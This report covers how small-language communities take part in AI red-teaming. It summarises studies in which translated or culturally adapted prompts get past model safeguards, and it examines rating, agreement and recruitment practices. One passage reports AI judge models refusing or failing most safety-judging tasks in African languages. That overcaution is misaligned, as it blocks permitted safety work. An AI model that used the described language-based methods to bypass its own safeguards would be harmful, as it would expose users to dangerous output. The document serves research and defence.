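# Involving small language communities in AI red-teaming without exploiting or exposing them

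## Why AI developers need speakers of small languages to test their models

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can record and fix the failure. This report concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models, mostly in English, to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid abuse and false advice. But the models also answer in many other languages, including some that nobody at the company can read. Developers, universities and government bodies therefore recruit native speakers, some paid and some volunteers, to write harmful prompts in their own language and judge the responses.

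Red-teaming projects with native speakers vary widely in size. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) worked with three native speakers for most of the languages they tested, and with one for Kiswahili. A Singapore government agency ran a challenge in which over 350 participants from nine Asian countries got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Both large and small projects leave behind safety data: the prompts, the models' answers, the ratings, and often lists of slurs, local definitions of harm and test scores.

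*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites examples of a model that, in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. In a similar, invented case, a contributor asks a chatbot in Hausa whether the powder that market traders sell against weevils is safe to leave on beans the family will eat tonight. The chatbot answers in good Hausa that it is. The contributor rates the answer 1 on a scale from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), and adds a note explaining what the powder contains and that a good answer would give a warning rather than refuse to help. The developer's engineers add the prompt and a corrected answer to the training data and retrain the model. They then ask the question again in wordings they had kept out of the training data, to check whether the model has learned about the powder or only memorised one sentence.

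Someone who only translated an English test would not have thought of the weevil powder. This is the argument for cultural adaptation, which means writing tests around harms as speakers of the language experience them.

### Little text, or few people

"Small language" can mean two things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A low-resource language has little digital text and few language tools, however many people speak it. Marx and Dunaiski follow a common convention and call a language low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training text. At 0.0011%, isiZulu is far below that threshold. Javanese is a standard example of a low-resource language, yet it has 83 million speakers according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues,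 2026). Bengali is another, with about 230 million native speakers according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026).

A small language community is a group of speakers so few, or with so little power, that outsiders can identify its members or override its interests. The clearest example is a community of a few thousand people who may all know one another.

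Where text is scarce, machine translation is poor, models have been trained on few examples of what to refuse, and software that grades answers makes more mistakes. Money helps with most of these problems. A company that wants fifty Javanese raters can hire fifty strangers, but it can't do that for a language with few speakers. Deleting a contributor's name from a dataset may hide nothing if only a dozen people could have written the sentence, and a list of local insults reveals something about the whole community, including people who never agreed to take part. Many Indigenous languages have both little text and few speakers. For them, as Lucas and colleagues note, even collecting more data can be ethically fraught without consent or a share in the benefits.

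Published research on small languages deals almost entirely with their scarcity of text, and there is little of it. Lucas and colleagues screened about 3,100 records and kept 207 studies of language-model safety. Of those, 189 covered only or mostly English, and 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages. What counts as "meaningfully" is a judgement, and the search included only publications written in English, so it would have missed work published in Indonesian or Portuguese, for example. Lucas and colleagues still think their figure overstates the true coverage.

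Mustafa and Wu reach a similar conclusion from a review of 27 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts). They found that 7 centre on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of 10 benchmarks of general ability. Researchers evidently know how to collect native data in these languages but have mostly not done so for safety. Central Asia, the Indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely absent. The languages that recur in the studies below, such as Javanese, Swahili, Yoruba and isiZulu, each have millions of speakers, so any conclusion drawn from these studies about a community of three thousand is extrapolation.

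### Does safety training carry over?

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach machine-translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The rate at which its safeguards failed rose from under 1% to 79%, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). A 2024 study by Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, even when users were not trying to get them.

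Lucas and colleagues offer an explanation of how such a gap arises, based mostly on experiments that Shen and colleagues published in 2024. Before safety training, an older open model gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate in high-resource and low-resource languages (77.4% and 80.4%). Training lowered both rates, but much more in high-resource languages (to 35.6%) than in low-resource ones (to 57.0%). The usual training method relies on a reward model, a second program that scores candidate answers so that training can push the chatbot towards the better ones. In low-resource languages, the reward models picked the better of two answers 49–50% of the time, which is no better than chance, so training on their scores teaches the chatbot nothing. Lucas and colleagues say that these numbers need independent replication on more languages.

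Both the 79% figure and the mechanism come from an earlier generation of models. Marx and Dunaiski retested plain translation on models from 2024 and 2025 and found that it had mostly stopped working. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of single translated prompts in any of their four African languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a remaining gap of similar size, with 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages (9.3%) and none to 75 prompts in English.

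The largest recent test found much worse results. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Among prompts that a model had handled safely in English, the translated versions drew unsafe answers at mean rates ranging from 21.9% to 44.4%.

The reported gap is large, but there are a few reasons to treat it with caution. Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (2026), which sells multilingual training data and would gain if people widely believed the gap was large. That alone should not count for much, since Migone also reports that nine of the ten models change rank depending on which of three methods one uses to estimate the same quantity, which makes the result harder to promote.

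A more important limitation is the measure itself, which counts prompts that get a safe answer in English and an unsafe one in isiZulu. Models answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some prompts that got a safe answer in English would get an unsafe one on a second English run. The rate would therefore be above zero even if the model were equally safe in both languages. The measure also leaves out prompts that get an unsafe answer in English and a refusal in isiZulu.

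Some models are more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 model configurations, each a model paired with a setting for how randomly it picks its words. Twenty-two configurations were more vulnerable in English, including all 16 of Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Claude, so they represent only a few models from three companies. Grok failed on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often showed the older pattern of greater vulnerability in low-resource languages, with their worst results in Swahili or Javanese.

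Zhang and colleagues then tried to separate the causes, using the statistics with which examiners tell a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. In their formula, the chance of a safe answer depends on how far the model's safety in a language, $A$, exceeds the prompt's difficulty in that language, $D$:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(A - D)\big), \qquad A = \theta + \delta, \qquad D = \beta + \gamma + \tau$$

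Here $\theta$ is the model's general safety and $\delta$ is its adjustment for the language. Within $D$, $\beta$ is the prompt's difficulty in English, $\gamma$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and $\tau$ is the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. $\alpha$ sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. In Javanese, 44% of prompts had extra difficulty beyond the general effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. So a model can do better in Javanese on average and still have more weaknesses to particular prompts, which the average will hide.

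Migone's result and this one are compatible because safety training carries over unevenly across languages, and the unevenness varies by model. It was fair to say in 2023 that models are less safe in low-resource languages, but that summary is now too simple.

### What bad translation does to the numbers

Nearly all these tests use direct translation, in which someone writes the prompts in English and software or a translator puts them into the other language. A bad translation can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is.

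A garbled prompt can make a model look safe. In Marx and Dunaiski's longer conversations, machine-translated isiXhosa and isiZulu prompts drew fewer harmful answers than English ones, but also more gibberish and more answers that did not address the question. When native speakers corrected the opening prompt and continued the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies, the share of harmful conversations rose from 45.7% to 58.0% in isiXhosa and from 49.1% to 61.7% in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. That is doubtful, because human testers also raised the rate in English, from 72.7% to 88.1%, where nothing needed translating. Some of the increase must come from having a person in the conversation who notices what the model is doing.

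The model's own poor grasp of the language causes the same problem. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four smaller models could summarise in English the aim of 99.2% of harmful English prompts, but only 10.0–48.4% of those in four lower-resource languages. In an audit of these models' harmless answers in Igbo and Swahili, only 17.9% were refusals, while 79.2% were evasions or failures to produce a sensible reply. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Yoruba. In the *Disentangling* audit, by contrast, most of the larger models' harmless answers were real refusals in every language. Zhang and colleagues also found an incomprehension rate of only 2.2% when they checked Grok, too low to explain its better results outside English.

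Mistranslation can also make a model look dangerous. In the prompt set that Zhang and colleagues used, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one language. A model that explains how to warm a car may then be scored as having helped with a theft. Native speakers found notable faults or worse in 11% of the 945 translations they rated. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$ across the whole set, so bad translation accounts for some of the strangest results and leaves most of the gap unexplained. It may matter more for Migone's 78 languages, because the language families that look worst are also those where translation tends to fail. Migone says that the two are confounded, although the differences between models remain under every control.

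Automated grading adds its own errors. The Frontier Model Forum describes a joint exercise by government institutes in which software graders' judgments differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Telugu and Japanese, even though Japanese has plenty of written text. The Forum recommends that native speakers do the adversarial testing and that developers validate software graders separately for each language. This seems right, and these grading errors are a stronger reason to involve speakers than any single bypass rate. Without a fluent reader, developers can't tell whether a low failure rate in Yoruba means the model handled harmful requests safely or misunderstood them.

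### Leaving speakers out, or bringing them in

Developers test models in small languages to protect the people who speak them and to guard against attackers, who can use translation tools to write prompts in languages they don't speak. These aims don't always lead to the same priorities. The Frontier Model Forum suggests full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages, chosen partly by number of speakers, and a minimum level of evaluation for low-resource ones. For attempts to get past safeguards, it suggests testing a wider range of languages, because attackers can exploit any language, however few people use it. This makes sense for security, but testers may approach a community of a few thousand because outsiders could use its language in an attack, well before anyone plans a product that works for its speakers.

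If nobody tests the model in their language, those speakers get the bad advice about the weevil powder and no one at the company finds out. If somebody does, a few people from a small pool spend their days writing and reading abuse, which can harm them, for a product that others own. Their neighbours may recognise who wrote what. A published test score may also show attackers that the language is an easy way around the model's safeguards. Lucas and colleagues argue that participation has to include the right to refuse, and Indigenous communities may have good reasons to use it. But if they refuse, the model will still answer in their language without having been tested in it.

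## What native speakers contribute when they write prompts and judge answers

A contributor may write prompts, judge the answers, or do both. One speaker's unusual local knowledge can be enough for a prompt, but when answers are judged, that speaker usually has one vote out of three.

### Translated harms and local harms

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compares translated and culturally adapted versions of the same safety test in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer to find out what translation misses. A model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, translated 500 harmful prompts from existing English datasets into each language. To make the adapted version of each prompt, the model reduced the English to its intent, left blanks for details such as the target and the place, and filled them with local material. Experts on each language and culture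 had gathered that material from news reports, laws and online forums. For example, a request to insult an ethnic group in New York would become a request to insult a group that people in the target country disparage. The experts then checked that the adapted prompts sounded natural and kept their intent.

Choi and colleagues put both versions to four fairly small open models, and a fifth model, GPT-4.1, judged which answers were harmful. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer, here averaged over the four models:

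| Language | Direct translation | Cultural adaptation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 |

The adapted prompts drew harmful answers more often than the translated ones in all 16 pairings of a model with a language, and in 44 of the 48 pairings of a language with a category of harm. Translated prompts underestimated the risk most for bias and hate in Khmer (by 24.4 points), security threats in Khmer (23.8), illegal activities in Korean (21.3) and bias and hate in Korean (20.8). For Korean, Choi and colleagues point to crimes such as rental fraud and deepfakes, and to tensions between regions and generations. For false information in Korean, however, the translated prompts drew harmful answers more often, by 15.5 points. Each of these category figures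 rests on about 42 prompts, so no single one deserves much weight.

Culture may not explain the whole gap. Choi and colleagues also scored each prompt from 0 to 5 on how well it fitted its category of harm. The Japanese translations averaged 3.24 and the adapted versions 4.61. For toxic language, the scores were 0.56 and 4.25. Some of the Japanese gap therefore probably comes from translations that were no longer harmful requests. But in Thai, which has the largest gap in attack success, the two versions fitted their categories about equally well (4.17 and 4.31). Adapted prompts may also work better because they are more specific. Choi and colleagues could have tested this by adding American detail to the English prompts, but they did not.

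Some evidence also suggests that local subject matter alone doesn't make a harmful request hard to spot. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), native speakers wrote safe and unsafe prompts on 1,338 topics particular to seven Southeast Asian countries. GPT-4o scored 98.1 out of 100 at separating the unsafe prompts from the safe ones in the local languages, compared with 92.3 on prompts translated from English. It scored only 59.7 on requests for content that promotes things people in each country consider wrong, where the human raters also disagreed more. Recognising a harmful prompt is a different task from answering it safely, so these results don't contradict Choi and colleagues. They do suggest that the hard cases are those where one has to know the place to see why the request is harmful.

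Every adapted prompt in the four-language study began as an English one. This method can test for a known harm in a Cambodian setting, but it can't find harms that exist only in Cambodia. Someone has to start from local problems to find those.

Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) describes how Tattle, an Indian group that studies online abuse, produced 2,000 Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crime for MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Tattle ran six workshops with 24 experts, including journalists, social workers and researchers. MLCommons had shown Tattle a sample of Hindi prompts from another vendor. Tattle concluded that the vendor had translated the hate prompts from American English, because several were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. In Tattle's own set of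 about 1,000 hate prompts, the most common targets were religious groups (228), women (178), LGBTQIA+ people (135) and castes (131). The vendor's prompts on sex-related crime suited India better, but their language was stiff and they left out many local practices, settings and relationships.

Tattle based this view on reading a sample of a competitor's work, not on a measured comparison. Still, a single Hindi-speaking reader could have caught the fault.

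The experts also changed what counted as harm. Under the MLCommons rules, an answer that merely states facts about a crime is not unsafe. The experts pointed out that in India it is illegal to identify the victim of a sex-related crime or to reveal the sex of a foetus, and that crowds of internet users have tried to find the names of victims in notorious rape cases. Tattle Civic Tech therefore added prompts that ask for facts that are illegal to disclose. The experts also noticed that when a user asked about self-harm or domestic violence, a model recommended services in other countries. No rule covered this failure, so a rater would mark the answer safe even though it is useless to someone in India.

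The experts mentioned certain regional forms of caste-based sexual violence only after long discussion, not when they sat down to write prompts. A speaker working alone to fill a quota might never have thought of them.

### Harms that the form had no box for

The largest collection of prompts from this kind of work is for image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. For *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab wrote prompts and looked at twelve images for each. They submitted any image they thought harmful, with an explanation. The resulting dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 submissions: 6,565 from Ghana, 5,152 from Nigeria, 7,536 from Karnataka and 6,886 from Punjab.

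Rastogi and colleagues compared the PLACES prompts with those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online challenge open to anyone. It used the same interface and drew 3,025 submissions from 104 people, an estimated 57% of them in North America. Only 83 prompts appear in both sets. Although PLACES was the local project, a smaller share of its prompts referred to particular cultures (58%, compared with 74% of the online prompts). The online prompts leaned towards art, while the students wrote more about food, places, rituals, social relations and law. A single person wrote most of the online prompts that had no counterpart in PLACES, so the 74% may partly reflect one contributor's habits.

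It is hard to say how much of the wider range of prompts comes from where the students live, because they also had training workshops, supervisors who checked their submissions, and regular feedback from the researchers urging them to draw on their own lives and surroundings. With the same coaching, North American volunteers might also have written more varied prompts.

Many students mixed English with local languages, as they do in speech. Rastogi and colleagues report that about 39% of the prompts that one safety filter flagged in English translation got past it in the original mixture. The filter also flagged some mixed prompts that it passed in English, so its overall rates were close, at 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the English ones. For a second filter the figures were 20.6% and 20.9%. Mixing languages therefore mostly changed which prompts the filters caught and had little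 effect on how many. A speaker would still notice individual errors, such as when one filter flagged a picture of a man holding a rope when the prompt used the Hausa word for rope.

The most useful material came from students who ticked "Other" and described, in their own words, a harm or method that the form did not list. About 15% of submissions include such a comment. Rastogi and colleagues used a language model to group the comments, then read through the groups themselves. They left out Nigeria, where almost nobody had written one. Many comments described what the researchers call normative dissonance, a mismatch between the usual categories of AI harm and the moral boundaries of the student's community. Students objected to pictures of people entering a temple in sandals, of a monitor lizard inside a house (a bad omen in Karnataka), and of Ga fishermen at work on a Tuesday, which is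 taboo in Ghana. One model was asked for an African man waving and showed him using his left hand, which is rude in the student's community. Another was asked for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, and drew a white man operating on a sheep.

All the participants were students, so they were younger, better educated and probably more exposed to Western media than their neighbours. The sessions and materials were in English. Older villagers might care more about the lizard, or might have different complaints. Rastogi and colleagues also warn that the language model may have missed whole themes when it grouped the comments, and that it was most likely to miss themes foreign to Western culture.

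They leave open how a model should respond to such norms. The answer depends partly on whether the user asked for the violation. Nobody asked for the left hand or the sheep, so those are plain mistakes. But someone who asks for Ga fishermen on a Tuesday wants that scene. If the model refuses, a Ghanaian film-maker can't use it to illustrate the taboo, and people who don't hold the belief have to follow it anyway. If it draws the scene, some people will take offence. A chatbot has an easier option, because it can help and also mention the custom.

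One partial solution is to record offence separately from danger. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer one verdict for safety and another for cultural appropriateness. Suppose a user in Taiwan asks whether to give a colleague a clock, and the model says yes. The answer is safe but culturally inappropriate, because "to give a clock" in Chinese sounds like the phrase for attending a funeral. With separate verdicts, this answer isn't counted the same as instructions for a weapon. The verdicts don't determine what the model should say, and Parrish and colleagues accept that some prompts have no single right answer.

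### From three opinions to one label

Pluralis is a set of 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, South Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each prompt pairs an image with a short text, such as "Should I eat this?" When Parrish and colleagues showed three leading models an image of camphor cubes and asked this question in Tamil, all three identified the camphor as sugar.

Raters had to be at least 18, fully bilingual in English and the target language, and experienced in relevant work. These requirements are sensible, but they exclude people who speak only the target language, who may most need a model that works in it.

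Each rater looks at the prompt and image, reads the model's answer and fills in a checklist on its quality. They then mark the answer safe, unsafe or unsure, then appropriate, inappropriate or unsure. They also give a bad answer a category and a severity from 1 to 5. The checklist keeps gibberish from passing as safe. For the same reason, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* has raters record separately, as yes or no, whether the model understood the prompt. They judged that Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts.

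Three people rate each answer independently. Parrish and colleagues then measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that raters show, $D_o$, with the disagreement one would expect if the same labels fell at random, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raters in Bangladesh and Singapore scored above 0.91, while those in Taiwan, Pakistan and India scored between 0.35 and 0.65. Korean raters scored above 0.9 on English prompts and about 0.5 on Korean ones.

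A vendor recruited the raters for the English prompts, while nine of the project's own researchers, most of them graduate students, rated the Korean ones. The scores therefore don't show that Koreans find harm harder to judge in Korean. Bangladesh's high score likewise comes from three volunteers who had been through the same training.

Finally, the majority decides the label, so an answer is labeled unsafe if two of the three raters call it unsafe. Developers then treat that label as correct when they test models or train software to rate answers.

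Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) follow much the same steps in *AFRIGUARD* for ten African languages, with about 2,000 prompts in each. For every language they hired three native speakers, mostly with backgrounds in linguistics, translation or education, plus a coordinator who checked a set of trial ratings before the main rating began. The raters judged the prompts, not a model's answers, marking each one safe or unsafe and putting it in one of ten categories. Average agreement was 0.985 on safety and 0.977 on category, far above most of the Pluralis scores.

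The material being rated probably explains much of the difference in agreement. Azime and colleagues had a model write two benign prompts and two "highly dangerous or illegal" ones for each scenario, and the two kinds are easy to tell apart. The Pluralis raters had the harder task of deciding whether an answer about a clock would offend someone. A high agreement score may mean only that the project avoided difficult cases.

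### When only some speakers recognise the insult

Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right, and majority voting does badly when only a minority has the relevant knowledge.

Suppose that 20% of a language's speakers belong to a group that alone recognises a certain word as a slur, while everyone else takes it for an ordinary word. A developer picks three raters at random. The majority will flag the word only if two or three of them belong to the group:

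$$P(\text{flagged}) = 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

The panel labels the slur "safe" about 90% of the time. Hiring more raters makes this worse. The chance of a flag falls to 5.8% with five raters and 3.3% with seven, because a larger panel reflects the population better and most of the population doesn't know the word.

The agreement score doesn't reveal the problem either. If one answer in twenty contained such a slur, and raters agreed perfectly on all the others, half of which were unsafe, alpha would still be about 0.97.

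Real panels are not random samples. All four Hindi raters for Pluralis and all four Tamil raters in India were Hindu. If only Muslims recognised a slur, the chance of those panels flagging it would be close to zero, rather than 10%. Parrish and colleagues list this kind of skew among their limitations, and note that their Singapore raters included Malay and Tamil groups but no Chinese group.

One remedy is to flag an answer whenever any rater objects. In the example, that raises the chance of catching the slur to 49% with three raters and 67% with five. But it also flags more harmless answers. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of them, three raters will together flag 14%, compared with under 1% by majority vote. When only one rater objects, it is better to ask that rater why, then show the answer to other people who might know whether the objection is right. This takes time, and in a small community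 it may mean asking people which group they belong to, which some would rather not say.

This is less of a problem when writing prompts. A member of the 20% can write a prompt around the slur and get it into the test without winning a vote. A project that hires minority speakers only as raters therefore wastes much of what they know.

### Sending raters back to look again

When raters in one of the AfriGuard languages had low agreement, Azime and colleagues told them so and asked them to review their labels carefully, without saying which prompts were in dispute. Agreement afterwards was high in every language.

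A second reading is reasonable because people make slips when they label 2,000 prompts, and rereading catches some of them. The raters didn't know where they had differed, so they couldn't copy the majority. But they did know that the project wanted more agreement, and an easy way to provide it is to guess what the other two raters will say instead of judging whether a prompt is harmful. In the slur example, only the rater who knows the word has a reason to back down.

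Readers can't tell from the published scores which of these happened. The scores all appear to date from after the review, so they don't show how many labels changed or in which direction. The three Wolof raters agreed on the category of every one of nearly 2,000 prompts, although Azime and colleagues say that a prompt can fall into several categories. It is hard to believe that three people judging separately would agree so completely, so perhaps the team had settled on a rule for overlapping cases.

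A developer could test whether review corrects raters' errors or makes them conform by keeping the first set of labels and adding some prompts with known answers, including a few that only a minority would recognise as harmful. If review corrects errors, raters should do better on these prompts the second time. If it produces conformity, they will agree more but do no better, or will do worse on the prompts that need minority knowledge. Review probably does more good than harm for prompts as clear-cut as most of those in AfriGuard, but it would be a mistake for answers like the ones in Pluralis, where the disagreement is often real.

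Tasawong and colleagues keep some of that disagreement. In the part of their test that prompts models for culturally harmful content, four people label each item safe or unsafe, and an item without a clear majority is labelled "sensitive". Raters split this way over criticism of Thailand's royal family, for example. This is more honest than pressing the raters to agree, but it does little to register harms that only a minority of speakers recognise. If "no clear majority" means a two–two split, the slur that 20% of speakers recognise would still be labelled safe 82% of the time. The main results also drop the third label. Because existing filters use only two labels, Tasawong and colleagues count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive answers as harmful.

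### Whether models can do the work instead

Models already write many of the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions of the four-language test. For AfriGuard, Grok 3 wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, Google Translate put them into the African languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. Azime and colleagues chose this method partly to spare people direct, repeated exposure to abusive material. Models have become better at drafting since 2024, when Tattle found that prompts from the open model Llama 3.1 needed a lot of reworking to sound like real Hindi speakers in real situations.

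Native speakers also checked whether Grok's scenarios were plausible for their country. In nine of the ten languages they approved about 99% or more, though a middling score of 3 out of 5 counted as approval. In Wolof they approved only 85%. Wolof has the least web text of the ten, about 5 megabytes in the collection that Azime and colleagues consulted, compared with 2,400 for Swahili. One language is weak evidence, but it suggests that model-written scenarios will get worse as written material becomes scarcer. Wolof still has about five million speakers, while a community of a few thousand may have almost no written material. Choi and colleagues' adapted prompts also depended on local news, laws and forum posts. A model can recombine what people have written down, but it is much less likely to come up with what Tattle's experts remembered only after an hour of talking.

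Judging is harder to hand over to an AI model. When Azime and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to judge answers to unsafe prompts in African languages, 71% of the judgements failed or were blocked. The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash was 36%, compared with 5% when the prompts were in English. They used GPT-5.6 Sol instead because it judged nearly everything.

Native speakers reviewed GPT-5.6 Sol's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba and agreed with 87–96% of them. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy to pass because the speakers judged whether the model's label was right instead of choosing their own. People who are unsure may go along with the answer they are shown.

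Parrish and colleagues got a far less encouraging result from a judge made up of several models that vote. On chatbots that seldom gave unsafe answers, it missed 61–68% of the violations that human raters had found. The two results are compatible because, when violations are rare, overall agreement is a very poor measure of whether a judge catches them. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are unsafe, a judge that misses 33 of them and raises no false alarms still classifies 96.7% of the answers correctly. Some of the misses may also be human error, given how often raters in India and Pakistan disagreed.

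Parrish and colleagues conclude that their judge is useful for sorting answers but can't replace people who know the culture. In their procedure, human experts review the answers on which the judging models give conflicting or uncertain judgments. If all the models miss the same problem in an answer, they will judge it safe, and no speaker will see it. A developer who uses such a judge would therefore also need speakers to read a random sample of the answers it passed.

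## How contributors are found and how the work is organised

A team that needs native speakers can hire them individually over the internet or go through an institution that already knows them. That choice affects who takes part and tends to settle who decides what counts as harm, often before contributors start writing.

### Hiring strangers

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited contributors most directly for *TukaBench*, which tests whether harmful prompts in seven African languages get past models' safeguards. The researchers, from two Canadian institutions and a Microsoft laboratory, hired native speakers through the freelancing website Upwork, without a local organisation as an intermediary. They looked for native fluency, experience of translation or annotation, and willingness to stay for several weeks. The 14 translators they hired, two for each language, all had at least a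 bachelor's degree, although the team doesn't list that among its criteria.

The freelance translators worked from English prompts. Some came from JailbreakBench, a public set of test prompts. People in Nigeria wrote others, and 343 of these remained after the team discarded the ones that GPT-5.2 refused too easily. Software translated all the prompts, and the freelancers corrected the results. For most prompts, they also swapped in local names and institutions, such as a Kenyan city for a Nigerian one in the Swahili version. The researchers answered questions in a separate Slack channel for each language and checked ten random prompts from every batch. The lead author also audited the localised prompts by translating them back into English with Google Translate. For six of the languages, the team then hired three more speakers to judge the models' answers.

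The translation work took about four weeks, which is fast for seven languages. The team set pay rates in conversation with the freelancers but gave them little say over the content. They had written instructions not to alter the underlying request. An Ethiopian translator could replace a Nigerian exam board with an Ethiopian one, but could not add a harm that the writers in Nigeria hadn't thought of. Without involving the freelancers, the researchers sorted the Nigerian prompts into JailbreakBench's ten categories of harm, which were aligned with OpenAI's usage policies.

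Akinode and colleagues were this strict because they wanted to compare languages with one another and with earlier English results, which they could not have done if each translator had changed the requests.

### Going through a university

A university can supply a few hundred speakers at once, along with teachers to supervise them. For PLACES, the large collection of prompts for image models, Rastogi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, signed contracts with four universities. In India, they deliberately avoided the largest cities and chose Mangalore in Karnataka and Phagwara in Punjab. The other two universities were in Cape Coast, Ghana, and Kano, Nigeria, where they already had contacts.

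Each partnership provided for up to 200 adult students to write 5,000 prompts over 12 weeks, with up to 15 faculty supervisors. Google paid the universities, which decided how to recruit and reward the students. The two Indian universities each kept a fixed group throughout and set weekly quotas. The other two paid by the prompt and offered extras such as certificates or internet data. These arrangements don't explain how much people wrote. The 81 contributors in Ghana averaged about 81 submissions, while the 183 in Nigeria averaged about 28.

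Work began with online workshops on AI safety, followed by campus events where students tried out ideas together. Supervisors then guided the students daily. The research team met the supervisors weekly and sent them monthly examples of prompts to encourage or discourage. It encouraged a request for the house of a primary school teacher in Kano, and discouraged prompts about national flowers, prompts using red paint (a well-known stand-in for blood) and short prompts such as "Indian man".

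This steering lost useful information. If fifty students independently complain about what a model draws for "Indian man", that is evidence that the fault is common and that ordinary users will run into it. Once supervisors have told students to stop sending such prompts, nobody can use the collection to estimate how often the fault occurs. The team also judged novelty by what it already knew about image models, so students could be discouraged from submitting a harm that the researchers knew about but that hadn't been fixed.

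Google's other African project looked for professionals instead of students. *Amplify Initiative* (Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-step method that Google Research and the AI Lab at Makerere University in Uganda tried out together. The team first found researchers to lead the work in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda. It then chose sensitive fields, such as health, education and finance, and split each into topics, partly using existing lists such as the World Health Organization's health topics for Africa. The topics determined whom to recruit, which for health included nurses, midwives and physicians. The team also listed kinds of harm, such as hate speech and misinformation, with advice from the local researchers, and identified the social groups that each might affect.

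The team then trained 259 people in person and on an Android app, which let them write queries only after they had finished the lessons. As they wrote, the app warned them if a query was too similar to an existing one. The final collection has 8,091 queries in English and six African languages, written by 155 people whom Rashid and colleagues credit as data authors. In a blog post, also called *Amplify Initiative*, Rashid (2025) adds that regional partners and country leads then translated the queries and checked them for fluency and local relevance.

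Rashid and colleagues wanted professionals partly because they can simulate other people's experience and write what a typical user would ask. One query concerns a type of clay that some Ugandan women eat during pregnancy. A midwife may have seen its effects on many women, while a woman who eats it may not think to ask about it. But a midwife can only guess how her patients would word the question when she isn't there, and she won't know what they hide from her. A project that recruited both midwives and patients could check each group's queries against the other's. Amplify defines an expert as someone with professional or academic expertise and "if possible" practical experience, which leaves most patients out.

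### People who already work on the problem

In mid-2024 MLCommons invited organisations around the world to propose projects that would extend or improve its safety benchmark. It received more than 20 proposals and chose the Indian group Tattle to write prompts in Hindi. MLCommons's main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture for their Hindi prompts. MLCommons then dealt with Tattle, which in turn dealt with the 24 experts.

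Tattle Civic Tech looked for people who belonged to, worked with or campaigned for groups that often face hate, or who knew how perpetrators think. It had already worked with most of the people it invited, and they recommended some of the others. This is a quick way to find people who trust the organiser and can talk about sexual violence in front of colleagues, but it also tends to produce a group that shares the organiser's outlook. The experts came from places such as fact-checking sites, feminist and queer organisations, and universities. Tattle would have been unlikely to invite a Hindi speaker who thought its idea of hate was too broad.

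The six workshops took place online in Hindi and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Experts split into groups of six to eight, each with a facilitator, and typed their prompts into a shared document. Some joined by phone and sent their prompts over WhatsApp for the facilitator to copy in. Tattle had chosen hate as the first topic because it had experience with the subject. For the second, the experts voted on five options from the MLCommons list, and most voters chose sex-related crimes.

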